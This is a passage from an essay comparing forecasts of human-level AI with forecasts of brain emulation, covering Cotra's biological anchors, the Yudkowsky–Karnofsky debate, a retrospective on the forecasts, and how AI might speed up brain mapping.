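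Two other assumptions raise the total. Cotra expected AI software to be less efficient than the brain. If it needs about 300 times as much computation, the total becomes 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. She also considered that an AI might have to act for hours before getting feedback on its performance. If each example lasts an hour instead of a second, the total rises to about 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra based some of her anchors on other biological quantities. One was the computation a person's brain does as the person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOP before any adjustment, and developers have since trained models with more. Another was all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. She weighted the anchors and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by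 2100.

### How much the level of detail moves the date

Suppose the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year. If the requirement is ten times higher, developers reach it later by

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

The table applies this to the 2008 roadmap's figures for running an emulation. In the third column, only the FLOP per second of experience changes. The fourth is based on the assumption that the number of parameters also grows in proportion to the level of detail, and the number of training examples in proportion to the parameters, so each tenfold increase in detail requires 100 times as much training compute.

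| Assumed computing power of the brain | FLOP/s | Delay with the same number of examples | Delay if examples grow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | None | None |
| Spiking neural network (level 4) | 10¹⁸ | 4 years | 9 years |
| Ion channels and detailed branches (level 5) | 10²² | 10 years | 20 years |
| Concentrations of chemicals (level 6) | 10²⁵ | 14 years | 29 years |

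A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power therefore doesn't matter much, but the forecast could move by decades depending on whether thought requires the chemistry inside each cell. This assumes that an artificial network has to do as much computation as the brain model, including the computation that simulates how cells keep themselves alive.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

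Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks the brain's computation is a poor basis for forecasting human-level AI, whatever level of detail is assumed. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that prediction to work, and he argues that they use computation just as differently.

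A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a quick act of perception. It makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of sequential steps a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often isn't possible, so a well-designed AI might need far fewer operations than a brain. The number of operations it needs also falls as researchers learn more about how to build AI, and Yudkowsky says nobody can graph that decline.

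In Yudkowsky's essay, a dialogue, one character suggests that general intelligence might require simulating every neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky accepts that copying a particular person might take that much detail, but he finds it absurd that an AI would need it. He takes more seriously the possibility that lasting changes inside neurons, such as those that strengthen synapses, do more computing than people assume.

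Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method describes one expensive way to build AI and estimates when someone could afford it. The method doesn't assume AI will work like a brain or like the neural networks of 2020. If a cheaper way exists, AI will come sooner, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive. Karnofsky makes the same point in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also defended Moravec, whose allowance for error stretched the forecast to 2020. Karnofsky thought this forecast was much better than the common assumption in 1988 that human-level AI wasn't worth thinking about.

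If Karnofsky is right, learning that neurons are more complicated than Carlsmith assumed would raise the upper limit on the computation needed for human-level AI but give little reason to expect such AI later. It would matter only if every method that needs less computation failed.

Yudkowsky's answer to this was that an upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy method works, and he guessed that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design probably would work with enough computing power. Language models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering, so they haven't tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind.

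### How the forecast has fared

In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that most of her assumptions were good but that her median date now looks about 20 years too late.

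Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software using it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% they had expected.

Cotra said that she spent the least time on her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Her main source was a study of image-recognition software, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and assumed a halving every two to three years. At the rate that Crox reports, the computation needed halves about every eight months. Alexander notes that the image-recognition study measured progress on a fairly easy task, and that algorithms improve much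 faster on hard ones.

Alexander says the forecast involves growth of about 12 factors of ten. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that takes 22 years from 2020, or until 2042. At 10.7-fold annual growth, it takes under 12 years, or until about 2032. Crox ran Davidson's full model with the new numbers and got 2030. At the faster rate, each factor of ten in the brain estimate shifts the date by about a year. The mistake about algorithms shifted it by about ten years, roughly the same effect as misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion.

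This supports part of Yudkowsky's criticism. He had said that nobody could predict how quickly knowledge of AI would improve, and the estimate of that rate was the one that turned out to be wrong. If current trends continue, he will also have been right to expect AI before the 2050s. But he had called the whole method worthless, and correcting a few growth rates was enough to make it agree with many current forecasts, though those could also be wrong.

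David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, also found a weakness in Cotra's estimate that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain. The estimate relied partly on comparing human inventions with natural organs, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provided little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

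### Borrowing the brain's learning algorithms

Byrnes would rather write the brain's learning algorithms as code than copy its neurons. He thinks human-like intelligence depends on those algorithms, and expects them to be much simpler than the biology that carries them out. If he is right, the code could leave out most of the cellular machinery of neurons.

Learning from reward shows how this could work. In a standard method that programmers use to train AI systems, the program calculates an error after each step:

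δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the program predicts from a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the program predicted a reward of 0.8, received 1 and predicts nothing further, δ is 0.2, so it raises its prediction for next time. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. They fire more after an unexpected reward and pause when an expected one doesn't come. A program can use this rule without simulating dopamine, its receptors or the cells that release it.

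A reader of Overcoming Bias who had worked in a neural simulation laboratory similarly reported that the laboratory found it easier to model a network with a simple learning rule than to model one neuron's chemistry in detail. Hanson's reply to such views is that even if each human task has a simple solution, a system that does all of them may have to be complicated. Byrnes could answer that most of the complexity comes from learning, so a programmer wouldn't have to write down any of what an adult knows.

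Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are complex and contain many specialised circuits for drives such as hunger and social feelings. An AI without copies of these circuits might not want or care about the same things as a person.

This approach is the hardest to put a date on. Nobody knows how many of the brain's algorithms remain to be discovered. Neuroscience or AI research could discover them, or neither might for a long time. A need for more biological detail wouldn't necessarily delay this approach, because researchers may need detailed experiments to find an algorithm but none of that detail to run it.

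### What current AI systems show

AI systems can now do a lot of demanding cognitive work without copying a brain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. These tasks are mostly in software, and many jobs require success more than half the time.

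Language models do well with units far simpler than neurons, but this doesn't show that a neuron-level emulation of a brain would think. Training adjusts a language model's connections to suit its simple units, whereas a brain's connections developed with active dendrites, neuromodulators and glia in place. Leaving those features out of an emulation may therefore stop it working, even though a different network can learn to work without them. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines instead of feathers, but the existence of aeroplanes doesn't show that a bird could fly without its feathers.

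### Why most writers expect AI first

Forecasts of human-level AI vary widely, partly because people define it differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, most dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come from people who expect today's methods to fail. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a much later date, but its definition is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives before 2100.

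| Forecast | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 2029 |
| Davidson's model with Crox's numbers | 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Sandberg, human emulation | 2064, if ever |

Even the experts' date for human-level AI is earlier than Sandberg's median date for emulation. But some experts forecast emulation as early as the mid-2040s, which is before the experts' date for AI. Human-level AI is therefore likely, but not certain, to come before emulation.

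The main reason to expect human-level AI before brain emulation is that AI developers don't need a brain scan. They can change a model, train a small version and see the result within days, whereas a team mapping a mouse brain may have to wait years to learn that it recorded the wrong molecules. AI also has far more money and people than brain emulation, which only a few hundred people work on directly. Schons became interested in emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer, but he writes for Asimov Press that the speed of AI progress has made him less sure it can. He now puts more weight on other uses, such as testing ideas about mental illness on a brain model before trying them on people.

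AI could also remove the economic reason for building emulations. If an emulation costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, an employer would need a strong reason to choose it over a cheaper program. Hanson's economy of emulated workers depends on emulations being the cheapest way to get human-level work done, which now looks unlikely.

### How AI could speed up emulation

AI already helps with the slowest part of mapping a brain. PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, checks about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, according to Asimov Press. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 850 years of continuous work, or five years if 170 such efforts ran at once. More capable AI could make fewer errors and might remove the need for human checking. It could also fit neuron models to recordings, propose plasticity rules and design experiments to choose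 between them.

Some steps would still take time. Tissue has to soak in chemicals before anyone can image it, and neurons grown in a dish need weeks or months to mature. To test whether a plasticity rule preserves a memory for six months, researchers have to compare it with an animal that has kept one that long. A human scan would also require building thousands of microscopes.

Suppose AI arrives when emulation is still R years away at the present pace. If F of those years consist of steps that can't go faster, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s, the remaining time is

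F + (R − F)/s

If advanced AI arrives in 2032 and emulation would otherwise have come in 2064, R is 32 years. If 5 of those years can't be shortened (F = 5) and AI makes the rest of the work 10 times faster (s = 10), the wait falls to 7.7 years and emulation arrives around 2040. Even with unlimited speed-up, it would take 5 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the date of a human emulation may depend more on when advanced AI arrives than on present trends in neuroscience.

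The level of detail would affect F more than s. A scan that records many proteins takes longer than one that records only shape, and a model that must learn for years needs longer tests than one that runs for a few seconds. AI might shorten F indirectly by finding which measurements a modeller can skip. It could remove one molecule at a time from a model of a mouse, predict what would change, and pick the few cases worth checking in a living animal.
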